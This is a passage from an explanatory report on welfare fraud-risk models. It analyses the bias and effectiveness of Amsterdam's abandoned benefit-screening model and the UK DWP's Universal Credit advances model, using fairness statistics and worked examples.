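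Weights like these would counteract the error if past investigators had been too suspicious of people with a non-Western nationality, but would introduce a new error if the difference was real. The files are consistent with both explanations, as the East clinic's diabetes records were.

On the 2021–22 applications, reweighting nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the share wrongly flagged. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did an existing gap in false positive rates between parents and others. Even when base rates differ, a model can equalise both the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong if it catches a larger share of positive cases in one group than in the other. Lighthouse therefore overstates the case in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

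Before the pilot, the Municipality of Amsterdam stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, wanted the experiment stopped, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications are fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women, for example, worse off than the averages suggested.

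### The pilot of 2023

In a 2023 pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse, but from April to July according to the city's register. The model led to more investigations, and these were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had requested. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test. In November the city ended the project, which had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant.

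The cut-off probably explains the extra investigations, because half the cases in the model's training data were positive. It doesn't readily explain the reversal. Lighthouse thinks a higher cut-off would easily fix the excess of flags, but finds the new gaps between groups harder to explain.

Reweighting could have contributed to the new gap by nationality, since it pushed scores in that direction. But the reweighted model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally on the 2021–22 applications, so overcorrection alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap by sex also reversed, although the city had made no correction for sex. The 2023 applicants may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that changed which groups the model misjudged.

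The investigators may also have judged applications differently in the pilot. In the first test, they knew that their verdict would not affect the applicant, but in the pilot it did. If they became more reluctant to call a doubtful application worth investigating, the measured number of wrong flags would rise even if the model stayed the same. Because the label is so subjective, using a different group of investigators could also raise that number.

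The gap between women and men could also be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, the gap would be 22%. A gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time even if the true rates were equal. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, it would appear only about 3% of the time.

The city could not exactly reproduce its earlier results for Lighthouse, which makes the comparison between the two tests less reliable. None of these explanations has been confirmed, and several could be true at once. If the same investigators regraded a mixed sample of files from both periods, without knowing which period each file came from, the city could at least distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in the investigators' judgement.

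The team had wanted about another year to refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, noted that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found biased. The 2021–22 figures support this, but the model took over the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there is no comparison of the two on the 2023 applications.

### Britain's advances model

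Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) granted 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Since May 2022 it has used a model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. A caseworker reviews each high-risk request and decides whether to pay.

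DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a register entry from December 2025, says the model learns from the outcomes of past advances. DWP withholds further details of the training data. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* adds that the data included past fraud referrals, so earlier suspicions may have influenced which claimants' outcomes the department knew.

Unlike Amsterdam, DWP has a random control group. It sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, mixed with a random sample of high-risk ones. Caseworkers don't see the risk rating and aren't told that the model generated the referral, so the rating can't easily influence their decisions. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), reports that caseworkers refused high-risk requests 2.9 times as often as requests in the control group.

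The assessment says that DWP combines the two samples "in equal proportions", which is hard to reconcile with this figure. Let h be the share of high-risk requests that caseworkers refuse, and l the share of low-risk ones. If the control group had equal numbers of each, the ratio would be

h / [(h + l)/2] = 2h / (h + l),

which can't exceed 2. DWP may instead have sampled the same percentage of each group, in which case the control group would resemble requests in general. The ratio also leaves the absolute rates open. If caseworkers refuse 2% of control requests, they refuse 5.8% of flagged ones, and nearly everyone the model flags is someone they go on to pay.

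### Who gets flagged, and who gets refused

The fairness assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The table compares each group with a reference group by how often the model flagged their requests and how often caseworkers refused the flagged ones.

| Group (reference group) | Flagged | Refused once flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 |
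| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples (single people) | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 comes from only 0.1% of the requests, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit. The figure for ages 55–65 is more troubling, because the model flagged these claimants 2.8 times as often as those aged 35–44, although caseworkers refused their flagged requests only slightly more than half as often. Claimants aged 55–65 were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to have a review that ended in payment.

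DWP considers a result good if both numbers are on the same side of 1. It found no problem for couples on that basis, because the model flagged them slightly less often than single people and caseworkers refused their flagged requests only about a quarter as often. But that low refusal rate means a flag on a couple's request was much weaker evidence of fraud.

Flags on non-UK nationals led to refusal about as often as flags on UK nationals (the ratio of 0.97 is not significantly different from 1). One reading is that fraudulent requests are more common among claims made under a non-UK nationality, and the model detects this. DWP stresses that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so such a pattern would not necessarily mean that real claimants of that nationality commit more fraud.

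The other reading is that caseworkers share the model's error, which DWP's figures would not reveal because they count a flag as correct whenever a caseworker refuses the request. Suppose the model flags 100 requests from UK nationals and 100 from other claimants, and 20 of the first group's requests are fraudulent but only 10 of the second's. Caseworkers refuse all 30 fraudulent requests, along with 10 genuine ones from non-UK claimants who can't produce the right documents in time. The refusal rate is then 20% for both groups, although twice as many of the UK nationals' flagged requests were fraudulent.

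Age was the only characteristic protected by the Equality Act that DWP measured. DWP analyses answers to its optional equality questions only if at least 70% of people respond, and too few flagged claimants did, so the assessment doesn't cover sex or race. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis from February 2024, obtained by the campaign group Public Law Project, had also found significant disparities, but that DWP had redacted the details.

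### The argument over keeping the model

DWP concluded in July 2025 that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. Its main argument is that the alternative is worse for honest claimants, who all used to have to prove their circumstances at a face-to-face appointment before DWP paid an advance. With the model, flagged claimants wait a median of one day longer if a caseworker approves their request, and can apply again if the caseworker refuses it. The department promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

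Critics object to the model partly because it saves little. In a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), Schofield, then the department's top official, put its direct savings at under £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, or roughly one refusal for every 600 advances granted. The NAO, Britain's spending watchdog, puts savings at £4.4 million since May 2022 and says older claimants and non-UK nationals are over-referred. A critic quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* said DWP justifies the tool by its effectiveness and the size of the fraud problem.

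DWP says that the model helped to more than halve fraud on advances. Schofield acknowledged that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure this fraud and instead infers its level from wider statistics. Its estimates were £20–85 million for 2021–22 and £0–60 million for 2024–25. The ranges overlap, and the department changed several other controls after 2020, so the model's share of any fall is unknown. The model may also have deterred fraudsters, who would not appear in the count of refusals.

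In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, closed its inquiry into the model without further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown it, partly through classified material, that "nationality, or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. Amsterdam's first model didn't use nationality either, but it still wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others. DWP's figure of 2.27 covers all foreign nationals together, so the IMA may have seen separate, more reassuring results for EU citizens.

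DWP does not appear to have published a newer fairness assessment by early October 2026, so the public can't yet tell whether retraining reduced the disparities. In July 2026 the department wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). It is also testing a second model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

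### What each test could detect

Suppose that 20% of migrants and 20% of other claimants break the rules, and that investigators detect every breach but also wrongly find against 10% of innocent migrants. They would record 200 + 80 = 280 breaches among 1,000 migrants, and 200 among 1,000 others. In Rotterdam's random sample, the gap between 28% and 20% would look like a real difference. Amsterdam's investigators would confirm the 80 false findings as correct flags, and Britain's caseworkers would refuse those migrants' requests. To find the error, an agency would need a second official to decide some of the same cases with the claimant's nationality hidden or switched, as in a correspondence experiment.

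The tests differ in how much they reveal about people the model did not flag. Rotterdam's random investigations included such people, so the city could have measured missed breaches and compared error rates between groups on a fair sample. Britain's control group also includes low-risk requests, but DWP has published no results for them by age or nationality. Amsterdam relied on ordinary caseworkers to notice cases its model missed.

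Wrong flags harmed nobody in Amsterdam's first test, and caseworkers in the British test don't know the model's output. A random audit without consequences for claimants would combine these advantages with Rotterdam's random selection, but any fraud the investigators missed would still count as an honest claim.
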